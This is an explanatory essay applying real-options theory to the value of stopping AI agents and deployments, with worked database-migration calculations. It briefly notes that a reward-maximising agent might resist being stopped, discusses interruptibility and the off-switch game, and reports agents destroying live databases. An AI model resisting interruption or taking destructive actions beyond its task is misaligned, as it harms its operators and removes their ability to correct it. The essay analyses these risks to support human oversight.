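# The value of being able to stop: abort options in AI planning and deployment

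## What an abort option is and where the idea comes from

An abort option is the right, but not the obligation, to stop a plan or a deployment before it ends. Economists call such rights real options and have studied them since the 1960s, mostly for factories, mines and oil leases. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent (a program that works through a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself) and to a company that has deployed an AI model. In both cases the work takes time and new information arrives along the way, so being able to stop may be valuable.

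Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database from an old system to a new one. The agent must copy the records, check the copy against the original, switch the company's website to the new system and then delete the old database. Halfway through checking, it finds that several thousand orders have lost their dates. It can continue and try to repair them, or it can exercise its abort option by stopping. An abort point is any moment when the agent can still stop with known consequences. This job has several abort points before the switch, perhaps one shortly after it, and none once the old database is deleted.

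The abort payoff is the salvage value after a stop (the old system still runs, and the list of faulty dates will help next time) minus the cost of cleaning up. It can be negative, for instance if customers have already placed orders in the new system and staff must move them back by hand. The agent may also make a false abort, which means stopping a plan that would have succeeded, for instance if the dates needed only a five-minute repair. An attempt to stop can also fail, for instance if a copying job keeps running on another machine. Exercise reliability is the probability that an attempted stop takes effect. The option value is the expected value of the migration with the abort option minus its expected value without it. The next section gives figures for this calculation.

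Agent Swarm's *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026) describes one such migration, in which a company moved its live data from a single file to a database server. AI agents wrote the new storage engine in a weekend, and the team copied 24 million rows three times. It switched the live system at 01:44, and the first error came two minutes later. Copying is easy to stop because the original data stays in place. After the switch, stopping means going back to the old database, which is usually harder.

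### What net present value leaves out

Firms usually judge a project by its net present value, or NPV. They forecast the cash it will bring in each year, discount each amount because money next year is worth less than money now, add up the results and subtract the cost. With an initial cost I, a cash flow C_t in year t and a discount rate r:

NPV = −I + Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t

The textbook rule is to invest when a project's net present value is at least zero. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) calls this rule incorrect for any investment that a firm cannot undo but could postpone.

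His example is a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100, so building now has a positive NPV of $300. That is the average of an $800 gain if the price rises and a $200 loss if it falls. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises gives up a little early revenue but avoids the loss. This plan is worth $386 today, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

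The arithmetic in the first calculation was correct, but it valued a fixed course of action when the firm could do better by adapting to what it learned. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis criticizes NPV in general for the same reason: it assumes that managers passively commit to one way of running the project. He keeps the ordinary NPV figure and adds the value of the options that active management brings, calling the total "expanded" NPV.

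### Waiting, abandoning and switching

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later decision about an actual project. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, credits the economist Stewart Myers with the term. A financial option is a contract over a share or another security. It can be a call, which is the right to buy at a fixed price, or a put, which is the right to sell at one. Both have counterparts in Trigeorgis's main example, an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land.

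The company can wait, holding the lease until it knows more about the oil price and building only if the value V of the finished project exceeds the outlay I. Its payoff is then max(V − I, 0), which is the payoff of a call option. Once the plant is running, the company can abandon it and sell the equipment for a salvage value A if that is worth more than carrying on. Its payoff is then max(V, A), which equals the project plus a put option. The company can also switch. For example, a refinery that runs on fuel oil, gas or electricity can change to whichever is cheapest and keep operating. In the database case, waiting would mean leaving the migration until after the holiday rush, switching would mean sending the records to a different new system, and abandoning would mean giving up the move and staying with the old system.

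An abort option is an option to abandon, often partway through. Trigeorgis treats that case separately, because a company that pays for construction in stages buys, with each instalment, the right to decide about the next. An agent's plan is closely analogous, except that an oil company that abandons a project usually has something to sell. An agent that stops with half the records moved may leave a mess that outweighs the value of the work, so A has to be the full payoff from aborting, including clean-up, and not just a resale price.

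All of this depends on irreversibility, the extent to which nobody can undo an action or recover what was spent on it. Pindyck's steel plant can only make steel, so its resale value falls when demand for steel falls, and the firm should treat the money as sunk. Trucks and office computers have other uses but still resell for well below their purchase price, so buying them is partly irreversible too.

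### A short history

Robichek and Van Horne (1967), in *Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting*, brought the option of abandoning a project into investment analysis. Their rule was to abandon a project once its abandonment value exceeds the present value of its expected remaining cash flows. When applying the rule, a firm has to include the chance to stop later in the value of continuing, or it will quit too early.

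Kensinger (1980), in *Project Abandonment as a Put Option*, thought that this approach, which writes abandonment into the cash-flow forecast as one more contingency, missed much of what makes the right valuable. He priced it as a put:

V = S₁ + S₂ + P(S₂, X, t)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the present values of the earnings before and after the date of the decision, X is what the assets would be worth if the firm abandoned the project, and P is the price of a put that expires after time t. Contrary to ordinary caution, riskier later earnings make the put more valuable, because its holder keeps the gains and can avoid the losses by abandoning the project. The put is also worth more when the value of the assets elsewhere does not rise and fall with the project. Kensinger's ideal project uses durable, off-the-shelf equipment for an untried purpose.

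Kensinger calculated the value with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing financial options, which requires news to build up gradually with "no sudden shocking surprises". That assumption may suit oil prices, but it is a poor description of a database at 01:46. Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, took up the same problem three years after Kensinger, and theirs is the work that Trigeorgis's survey cites for the option to abandon.

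Environmental economists had meanwhile arrived at a related idea in a different way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs is, in some important cases, a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

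The reason is clearest in the two-period version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives. A planner can develop a tract of land now, permanently, or leave it alone and decide again next period. Next period's benefit is B(1, θ) with development and B(0, θ) without it, and the unknown θ becomes known just before the later decision. If the planner leaves the land alone now, the gain from deciding after the news instead of before it is

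E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the expected value. This is never negative, because a planner who has seen θ can pick the better use in each case, while one who chooses in advance must live with a single choice across all of them. The difference is the quasi-option value. The definition in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of that organisation's guide to cost-benefit analysis, is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

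*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) was the first detailed exposition of the investment side of the theory. Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally equivalent to the environmental economists' quasi-option value, whereas *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats them as two concepts. The two values differ in the widget factory example. If the firm commits today to building next year, whatever the price, its plan is worth $273. If it learns the price before deciding, the plan is worth $386, so the quasi-option value is a little under $114. Dixit and Pindyck's measure instead compares the $386 with the $300 from the best plan that involves no waiting, which gives $86. The difference of about $27 is the cost of the delay. The option value of an abort is the same kind of measure as Dixit and Pindyck's, since it compares the best plan with the option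 to the best plan without it.

There is little environmental evidence on how large such values are. The OECD chapter describes an early estimate for Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. If a company has badly misjudged what its project is worth, an abort option will not make up for the error.

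### The vocabulary of planning

AI researchers have their own terms for decisions that unfold over time, taken from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes these decisions as a loop in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the past that matters for what happens next, such as which records it has copied and which system is live. The agent takes an action, such as copying the next batch, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state.

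A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, and *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines the return from time t as

R(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where each r is a reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This is the NPV sum in other clothes. A discount rate of 10 percent corresponds to a γ of about 0.91.

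An ordinary net present value calculation values one fixed sequence of actions, whereas a policy specifies what to do in every state, including those in which things have gone wrong. If stopping is one of the available actions, the value of the best policy already includes the value of the abort option, so it doesn't need to be added separately.

A stop takes the agent to a terminal state, where the episode ends. Under the definition in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), no further reward follows a terminal state, so its value is always zero. The old database that still runs and the weekend that staff spend repairing orders therefore don't count unless the designer includes them in the last reward before the end. Leaving out the repairs makes stopping too attractive to the agent, and leaving out the database's salvage value has the opposite effect.

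### Who holds the stop

An abort is self-held if the agent decides to stop, and outside-held if a user, operator, developer or authority makes that decision. Sutton and Barto's chapter counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By that rule, a self-held abort is one of the agent's actions, while an outside-held abort is an event in the environment that sends the agent to a terminal state with some probability. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the agent may still be able to predict rather well when its operators will step in.

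An abort option can be held by the agent itself or by a person outside it, and the holder's judgement and interests govern the stop. An agent that maximises return will stop when it estimates that stopping will bring a higher return than continuing, so its decision will ignore anything the company cares about that its reward leaves out. An outside person may know things the agent does not and answers to other interests, but has to notice the trouble in time.

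Most of the investment literature did not need this distinction, because a mine cannot resist a manager's decision to close it. A capable agent might resist being stopped, since stopping can reduce its reward and some of its actions may make a stop less likely. An agent has interruptibility if others can stop or redirect it and it does not act to prevent this. Interruptibility does not always come at the agent's expense. In the off-switch game, a model discussed in a later section, an agent can do better by its own standards if it lets a human decide whether to stop it.

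### When the option has value

Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve name three factors behind the theory of irreversible investment: uncertain cash flows, at least partial irreversibility, and some freedom over timing. The conditions for a useful abort option are similar. There must be uncertainty, information must arrive before the plan ends, and stopping at that point must still change the outcome. If any of these conditions fails, the option adds nothing to a plan that was worth starting.

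The uncertainty has to be the kind that could reverse the decision. If even the worst migration would leave the company better off than keeping the old system, doubts about how well it will go are no reason to stop.

Fisher argues that postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker will learn something, and that learning it is valuable only because the decision is still open. But an agent can fail to learn what it needs to know. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July an agent running the model Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. An abort option held by the agent itself is little use against that kind of error, because an agent that believes it is working on a test copy sees no reason to stop.

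*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes how the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Somebody watching the screen would barely have had time to read the command. An abort option held by someone outside the agent might have caught the mistake, but only if it came before the deletion began, for example as a request for approval.

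Irreversibility therefore matters differently before and after an action begins. A firm that has not yet built its factory has reason to wait because it could not undo the construction. Once an agent has started work, the option to abort is valuable only while some of the damage can still be avoided. The options to wait and to abort can also substitute for each other. A company that can return to its old database within an hour has less reason to spend a month deciding whether to move.

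## How to calculate what an abort option is worth

Suppose the database migration costs 10 to start, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. It has a 0.7 probability of success, in which case the company gains 100. If it fails, the company loses 150 in missing orders, refunds and repairs. After copying the data but before switching to the new system, the agent can stop at a cost of 5, so the abort payoff is −5. The job takes only a few days, so we can ignore discounting.

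If the company had to see the migration through once it began, it could expect

−10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 15

Now suppose that a check at the half-way point always reveals whether the migration is going to fail. The agent stops in exactly those cases, and the company pays 5 instead of losing 150:

−10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 5 = 58.5

No warning can do better than a perfect one, so this abort point can never be worth more than the difference, 43.5.

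Real checks make mistakes. Say that this one flags 80 percent of the migrations that would fail and also, wrongly, 10 percent of those that would succeed. There are then four possible cases, with these probabilities:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration would fail | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Migration would succeed | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Backward induction means settling the last decision first and using the answer to value the earlier ones. Here the last decision comes half-way through. A warning appears with probability 0.31, and only 0.07/0.31 of the flagged migrations, about 23 percent, would succeed. Continuing after a warning is therefore worth about −94, and stopping, at −5, is far better. Without a warning the chance of success is 91 percent and continuing is worth about 78, so the agent should go on. Back at the start, the plan is worth

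−10 + 0.31 × (−5) + 0.69 × 78.26 = 42.45

The option value is 42.45 − 15 = 27.45. The company should pay at most this much for the check and the abort point together, whether it spends the money on a test system or on an engineer to keep watch.

Counting gains and losses separately gives the same 27.45. Catching failures saves 0.24 × 145 = 34.8, and false aborts lose 0.07 × 105 = 7.35, because each one gives up a gain of 100 and adds a clean-up loss of 5. For a check that catches a share h of failures and wrongly flags a share f of successes, the option is worth 43.5h − 73.5f, as long as that is positive. Reducing f by one percentage point is therefore worth more (0.735) than raising h by one percentage point (0.435). False alarms matter more here because most of these migrations would have succeeded, although people who design alarms tend to worry more about missed failures.

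An abort option can also make a bad plan worth starting. If the chance of success were only 0.6, the migration would be worth −10 without the check and 30.1 with it. The option value is then 40.1 by definition, but the company should pay at most 30.1 for the check, because it could refuse the migration and get zero.

A textbook chapter, *The Options to Expand and to Abandon*, works through an invented example. Lear Aircraft asks Airbus to put $500 million into a joint venture, but Airbus declines because it values its share of the cash flows at $480 million. Lear then offers to buy Airbus out for $400 million at any time in the next five years. With a standard deviation of 25 percent in the project's value, the Black-Scholes formula values this option at about $40 million. This is more than the $20 million shortfall, so Airbus should join. Lear has given Airbus something worth $40 million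 and needs to earn that back from the venture. A binomial tree, which moves the project's value up or down in steps, values the same option at $46 million, presumably because it lets Airbus sell at any step and not only at the end.

### Stops that fail and warnings that change nothing

The calculation so far assumes that a stop always works. Suppose it works with probability q, the exercise reliability, and that otherwise the migration continues as if nobody had tried to stop it. The option is then worth 27.45q, or about 13.7 at a reliability of 50 percent. Trying to stop still makes sense, since a 50 percent chance of losing only 5 is better than continuing for certain with a plan worth −94.

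This proportion holds only if stops fail equally often in good and bad migrations. That may be optimistic, since whatever is making a migration fail could easily make the stop fail too. If a stop always works on a healthy migration but only half the time on a failing one, the option is worth 0.5 × 34.8 − 7.35, or about 10. If it works on fewer than about 21 percent of failing migrations, the company does better to ignore the warnings, because the losses from false aborts would exceed the losses it prevents.

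The same formula applies whether the agent or an outside operator can abort, but the figures differ. If an agent's check relies on the same mistaken beliefs as its plan, h, the chance of catching a failure, is lower. For an operator, a warning that arrives after the last abort point counts as a missed failure, even if it is accurate.

The option is worth nothing when no warning could change the decision. If the migration's chance of success rises to 0.99 and the check stays the same, most warnings are false alarms. Even after a warning, the chance of success is above 92 percent and continuing is worth about 81, so the agent should ignore it. If the company ordered the agent to obey every warning, the average migration would be worth about 9.2 less, because false aborts would lose 10.4 and prevented failures would save only 1.2. With this check and these payoffs, warnings are worth obeying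 only when the initial chance of success is below about 92 percent.

So an agent that continues past a warning has not necessarily malfunctioned. But its operators can only tell whether it has if they know its estimate of 0.99 and have some reason to trust that estimate.

### The general equation

Most plans have more than one abort point, and at each of them the agent compares the same two quantities. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, give the standard equation. In the notation of reinforcement learning it is

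V(s) = max{ A(s), r(s) + γ E[V(s′) | s] }

V(s) is the value of being in state s with the plan still running, and A(s) is the payoff from aborting in that state. Continuing has an expected value of r(s) + γE[V(s′)], where r(s) is the reward from one more step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The agent should stop when A(s) is greater than the expected value of continuing.

V appears on both sides of the equation because the value of continuing includes the right to stop later. If the plan has a last step, you can start there and work backwards, as with the migration. If it has no fixed end, you can start with any bounded guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Under the usual conditions (bounded payoffs and a discount factor below 1), the guesses converge on the one correct answer.

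The value of an abort option depends on which later stops are available. Suppose that the company can also go back to the old database shortly after the switch, at a cost of 60, and that by then it always knows whether the migration has failed. A failure now costs 60 instead of 150. The plan is worth 42 without the half-way check and 47.85 with it, so the check adds only 5.85, compared with 27.45 when there was no late stop. The late stop on its own is worth 27, and the two together are worth 32.85, not the 54.45 obtained by adding their separate values. A company that values each of its safeguards separately and adds the figures will overestimate its protection.

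### When the value moves all the time

The owner of a mine or an online service can close it on any day, not just at a half-way point. The usual model for its value V is geometric Brownian motion, in which V rises or falls by small random percentages at every moment and never jumps. The volatility σ measures how large these changes are over a year. Let A be the salvage value, r the interest rate and q (redefined here) the payout rate, which is the cash the project brings in each year as a share of its value.

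While the owner waits, the option's value has the form C·Vᵇ, where b solves the quadratic

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − q)b − r = 0

This has one positive and one negative root. The negative one applies here, because the right to abandon must become worthless as the project becomes very valuable. Two more conditions fix the constant C and the trigger V*, the value at which the owner should abandon. At V* the option must be worth exactly what exercising it brings, A − V*, and the two values must also meet with the same slope, since otherwise the owner could gain by stopping a little earlier or later. Solving them gives

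V* = b/(b − 1) × A

which is the rule that Kwok, in *American Options*, derives for a put that never expires.

If the interest and payout rates are both 5 percent and volatility is 20 percent, b is about −1.16 and the owner should abandon when the project's value has fallen to 54 percent of salvage. At a volatility of 40 percent, b is about −0.44 and the trigger falls to 30 percent of salvage. An owner who could sell the equipment for $100 today should therefore keep running a project worth $60 in the first case, and one worth $35 in the second. An owner who only compared the two values would sell as soon as the project was worth less than $100.

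Volatility also makes the option worth more. For a project worth $100 with a salvage value of $100, the right to abandon is worth about $22.50 at 20 percent volatility and $41.40 at 40 percent. As Kensinger pointed out, the owner keeps the gains from wider swings and can avoid the losses. Stopping gives up this advantage for good, so at higher volatility the project's value must fall further before abandoning it makes sense.

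In this model, the reason to ever stop is that the owner earns interest on the salvage money from the day they receive it. Kwok notes that it is never right to exercise the put early when the interest rate is zero.

In the formula, "volatility" means only how much the market will change over the coming years. *The Options to Expand and to Abandon* distinguishes this from uncertainty about what the market is worth today, which market research can reduce.

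The formula also breaks down if the abort payoff is negative. A value that follows geometric Brownian motion never falls below zero, so nobody would pay to be rid of it. Delaney and Thijssen (2026), in *An alternative perspective on the classical solution to an optimal stopping problem*, avoid this by separating income from a fixed running cost c and a one-off cost K of leaving. Only the income follows geometric Brownian motion, with occasional jumps. Abandoning can then make sense only if c is greater than the yearly interest on K. At 5 percent interest, a firm that would have to pay $10 million in severance should never close a plant that costs less than $500,000 a year to run.

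*Alternative Price Dynamics and Valuation of Flexible Strategies* (Bertolosi, Fusai and Kyriakou, 2025) compared geometric Brownian motion with three other price models, including two in which prices tend to return to a long-run average. In moderately volatile markets, the best strategy hardly changed from one model to another, but none of the four includes price jumps. The managers in these models could also suspend production and restart it later. When they would suspend a project before abandoning it, the price at which they should abandon it was lower than for a project that could not be suspended.

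Sudden drops are harder to handle because they can carry the value straight past the trigger. Without jumps, a falling value passes through every level on the way down, so the owner can always stop exactly at the trigger. Delaney and Thijssen found that when drops are large or frequent, the standard method can set the trigger too high, so that the firm quits when it would do better to wait. They propose a lower trigger, the point at which the loss from running for one more period equals the interest saved by not yet paying K. This proposal is not a complete solution. Just above the new trigger, the value it gives for carrying on is lower than the payoff from stopping at once, and they prove only that it meets one of the two conditions for a full solution.

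For most agent tasks, a decision tree with a few abort points is a better tool than the continuous formula. The formula suits a deployed service whose value drifts over months, whereas a task like a migration is more likely to go wrong in a single step.

### Late to enter, late to leave

A firm that abandons a project may be able to return by paying the entry cost again, which gives it two triggers instead of one, the first for leaving and the second for returning. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) treats an idle firm and an active firm as options on each other, because the idle firm can pay to become active and the active firm can become idle again.

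Suppose a firm can make one unit a year for $100, pays $400 to enter the market and can leave for free. Interest is 2.5 percent, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10 percent. By Dixit's equations, the firm should wait to enter until the price reaches about $147, then stay until it falls to about $77. By the conventional rule, it should enter when the price exceeds $110, which covers the running cost and the interest on the $400, and leave when the price falls below $100.

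Between $77 and $147, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active, although both face the same price and costs. Economists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Uncertainty widens the gap on both sides, since a firm that enters may soon regret spending the $400, and a firm that leaves may soon have to pay it again. Dixit found that the effect is significant even when sunk costs are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses it to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. An agent that must spend resources to restart a plan it has dropped faces a similar gap, which the next section discusses.

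Waiting longer is not always right. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a research project in which the firm knows neither when a discovery will come nor what it will be worth. The firm may do best to abandon such a project earlier than the conventional rule says, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

### Whose value, and at what price

Option pricing began with traded shares, and its main method depends on trading. If a portfolio of shares and bonds pays exactly what an option pays in every case, the two must have the same price, or somebody could make a riskless profit from the difference. People can therefore agree on the option's price without agreeing on the probabilities or on how much they dislike risk.

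An oil company can do part of this. *Valuing Oil Properties* points out that it can hedge the oil price with futures contracts, but no security pays out when a particular reservoir produces less than expected. None of the risks in a database migration can be hedged either. Smith (1999), in *Much Ado About Options*, argues that option pricing still applies in such cases. He says analysts should use market prices to adjust the probabilities of the risks that markets cover, leave the other probabilities unadjusted, and then take expected values and discount at the risk-free rate. For the migration, this gives 42.45 again.

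Decision analysts had been drawing trees that included later decisions since the 1960s, and Smith reports that many of them wondered whether real options were anything new. *Valuing Risky Projects* proves that decision trees and real options methods give the same value when analysts apply both correctly. In practice the results often differ, and *The Options to Expand and to Abandon* traces this to the discount rate. Analysts tend to use a single rate throughout a decision tree, although the right to abandon changes how much risk remains on each branch.

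The value of an abort option also depends on whose gains and losses go into the tree. Smith notes that decision analysis values a project by the beliefs and preferences of one person or firm, and corporate finance by what the market would pay for it. Neither method necessarily counts everyone who is harmed. Suppose that the company bears 50 of the 150 that a failed migration costs, and its customers bear the other 100. The abort option is then worth 0.24 × 45 − 7.35 = 3.45 to the company, but still 27.45 to the company and its customers together. Paying 10 for an on-call engineer is therefore worthwhile for the group but not for the company alone. If the company's share of the loss fell below about 36, it would have no reason to act on the warning.

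The same calculation applies to an agent whose reward counts only part of the damage. Giving an operator the power to stop the agent won't help if the operator answers only to the company.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The example uses 0.7 as the chance of success. A company that has moved a hundred databases can estimate this chance by counting how many of the moves succeeded, but a company about to let an agent do it for the first time may be unable to say whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.9.

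If it is willing to average over its guesses, the plan is still worth 42.45, as long as the average is 0.7 and the same check applies. But many people don't treat unknown odds this way. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, most people preferred to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Economists call such unknown odds ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, and reserve "risk" for known odds. Miao and Wang model a decision maker who considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each action by the worst of them.

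At the halfway point of the migration, with no check, continuing is worth 25 if the probability of success is 0.7, so the agent should go on. A cautious company that thinks the probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 uses 0.5. Continuing is then worth −25, so the company stops and pays the 5. Ambiguity makes the company stop sooner, whereas volatility made the mine owner wait. But if the cost of stopping is also unclear and could be as high as 40, the company goes on, because the worst case for stopping (−40) is worse than the worst case for continuing (−25).

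Miao and Wang prove in general that ambiguity about a project's future lowers the value of the option and brings the exit forward, while ambiguity about what the owner gets after leaving delays the exit. If the owner knows nothing about future profits, waiting has no value, and the best policy is to apply the net present value rule to the worst case.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, by Izhakian and Yermack, found that executives hold their stock options longer when the share price is volatile and tend to exercise them early when ambiguity is high. These options are rights to buy shares, not to abandon a project, and the study describes what executives do, which may not be what they should do. Still, it suggests that "uncertainty" is too vague a term for deciding when to stop, because a developer who can't put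 a probability on failure is in a different position from one who knows the probabilities but faces a wide range of outcomes.

### When the loss has no limit

The figures so far assume that a failure costs 150. If it costs L instead, the abort option is worth 0.24L − 8.55, and the plan with the option is worth 51.45 − 0.06L. As L grows, the option becomes worth more but the plan becomes worth less, because the check misses one failure in five. If a failure costs 1,500, for example, the option is worth about 351, but the plan is worth about −39. The company should not start the plan if a failure would cost more than about 860, however much the option is worth.

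A larger loss also changes what the agent should do in the very safe migration, which has a 0.99 chance of success. The agent was right to ignore the warning there because the loss from a failure was only 150. If that loss is more than about 1,300, the agent should stop at every warning, even though more than nine in ten of those warnings are false. People who run dangerous systems sometimes accept many false aborts, and this can be rational.

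In the extreme case, the calculation has no answer. The economist Nordhaus discusses Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which came out of the debate on climate policy. Under this theorem, expected utility may not exist as a finite number if the distribution of outcomes has fat tails, meaning extreme losses are not rare enough to be negligible, and people are also strongly averse to risk. Standard cost-benefit analysis then has nothing to compare. A botched migration does not meet these conditions because its cost to the company cannot exceed what the company is worth, but that limit does not apply to a failure that also harms outsiders.

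If the expected loss from a failure is infinite, the value of an imperfect abort option is undefined. The plan is infinitely bad without the check, and it is still infinitely bad with the check because 6 percent of migrations fail with no warning. The option value would therefore be the difference between two infinities. The company can still compare probabilities, since the check cuts the chance of disaster from 30 percent to 6 percent. To decide whether 6 percent is low enough to start, someone has to set a limit on acceptable danger before the work begins.

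## When commitment is worth more than the freedom to stop

The half-way abort point in the database migration is worth 27.45, but the company bears its costs whether or not it ever stops the migration. Someone must write and run the check, the old system stays in service longer, and the switch and its benefits come later. If these costs total 10, the abort point is still worth having. But if the company can also go back shortly after the switch, the half-way check adds only 5.85, which is less than it costs.

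The company can estimate those costs from its own accounts, but other costs depend on how outsiders react. Partners may refuse to rely on a plan that the company might drop, and rivals may push harder against a company that can back down. Either reaction can leave the company worse off with an abort option than without one.

### Burning bridges

Suppose a bus company has just started serving a route with enough passengers for only one operator. It earns 100 if it is alone on the route, but if a rival joins, each of them loses 50. The first company can withdraw at a cost of 10, and would do so if the rival came, since losing 10 is better than losing 50. The rival can predict this, so it enters and takes the route.

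If the first company had signed a depot lease that made withdrawing cost 60, it would stay and fight if the rival entered. The rival would therefore expect to lose 50 and keep away, and the first company would earn 100 instead of losing 10. Being able to withdraw cheaply thus has an option value of −110 for the first company.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator's power over an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the founders of modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out the strategic importance of firm commitments.

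In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer says he will not go above $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

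This can go wrong in several ways. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Similarly, a bus company with a secret lease would face the rival anyway and lose 50. The seller might also offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Or both sides may commit at once. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who each mail a binding final offer before the other's arrives, so there is no sale even though both wanted one. If both bus companies sign long leases, both lose 50.

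Even a visible commitment may be a bad idea if it doesn't prevent the fight. In *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, Pecorino (2018) studied a standard contest model in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort. Burning a bridge can improve a player's chance of winning, but usually makes losing worse. Pecorino found that burning a bridge can raise the player's expected payoff only if the model's scale parameter is above 1, which means, roughly, that a small lead in effort brings a more than proportional lead in the odds.

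If a company's AI agent cannot raise its offer in a negotiation but its operator can, the company is not committed to that offer, because the seller will appeal to the operator. The company may therefore be tempted to remove the operator's power to intervene. That would strengthen its bargaining position, but nobody could then stop the agent if it did something harmful. It would be safer to remove only the operator's power to raise the offer and keep the power to shut the agent down, though this works only if the seller believes that the company will not use a shutdown to reopen the bargaining.

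### Why options still cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

None of this contradicts the rule that a right without a duty never has negative value. That rule holds the rest of the world fixed. Write u(a, b) for the company's payoff when it does a and everyone else does b. For any given b,

max{u(continue, b), u(stop, b)} ≥ u(continue, b)

because a company that doesn't want to stop can ignore the option.

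In the bus example, if the rival enters regardless, the right to withdraw is worth −10 − (−50) = 40. If the rival stays out regardless, the right is worth zero, so it is never negative when the rival's choice is fixed. The −110 arises because the right to withdraw changes the rival's choice. The rival's entry reduces the company's payoff from 100 to −50 if the company cannot withdraw, a loss of 150, and the right to withdraw recovers only 40 of that.

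Having a backup plan does not make a database more likely to fail, so the calculations for the migration were valid as long as nobody else reacted to the abort point. It also helps if nobody else knows about the option, because then they cannot react to it.

Whoever decides later must also want the same things as whoever made the plan. A person who expects to give up a language course in a bad week, and to regret it, may do well to pay the whole fee in advance. The later self is in effect another player, and paying in advance makes it less likely to quit. An agent has the same reason to bind itself if it expects its goals or judgement to get worse during the task, but it has a reason to keep the option to stop if it expects to learn something useful.

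### Paying for the right to stop

Partners, unlike rivals, both want the plan to succeed. Suppose a delivery firm could connect its software to the company's new database. The work would cost the firm 20. If the migration succeeds, the connection would earn the firm 30 and raise the company's gain from 100 to 150.

If the company could not stop, the migration would succeed with probability 0.70, and the delivery firm would expect to earn 0.70 × 30 − 20 = 1. With the imperfect halfway check, false aborts reduce the chance of success to 0.63, and the firm would expect to lose 1.1. It would therefore refuse to join unless the company gave up the right to stop. A promise to continue would not help, because after a warning the company would expect to lose about 82 by continuing and only 5 by stopping.

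| What the company arranges | Does the delivery firm take part? | Value of the plan to the company |
|---|---|---|
| It can stop freely | No | 42.45 |
| It cannot stop | Yes | 50 |
| It can stop but must then pay the delivery firm 4 | Yes | 72.71 |

Complete commitment is better for the company than complete freedom, but a cancellation payment is much better than either. It gives the delivery firm just enough protection, and the company can still avoid most of the migrations that would fail. For this to work, the delivery firm must be able to enforce the contract and tell whether the company has stopped. Where those conditions hold, a company that worries about partners' trust should usually offer a cancellation payment before it considers making stopping impossible.

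### Repair, replan or abandon

An agent whose plan breaks can often do something between carrying on and giving up. If an airline cancels a flight in the middle of a trip that an agent has arranged, the agent can replace the flight and keep the hotels, or it can plan the remaining days again from nothing. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proposes a theory of this choice that includes the cost to other people of changing the plan. The three payoffs are:

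Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·δ_R(d)·n

Replan: V − c_P − σ·δ_P·n

Abandon: W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, W is the abort payoff, and n is the number of steps left. The effective depth d is the share of those steps that the damage reaches. A repaired plan is worse than the best new one by Δ(d). The losses from working out a repair and a new plan are c_R(d) and c_P. A repair changes the old plan by δ_R(d) per step, and a new plan changes it by δ_P per step. The stability price σ is the loss that each unit of change causes the people who rely on the plan.

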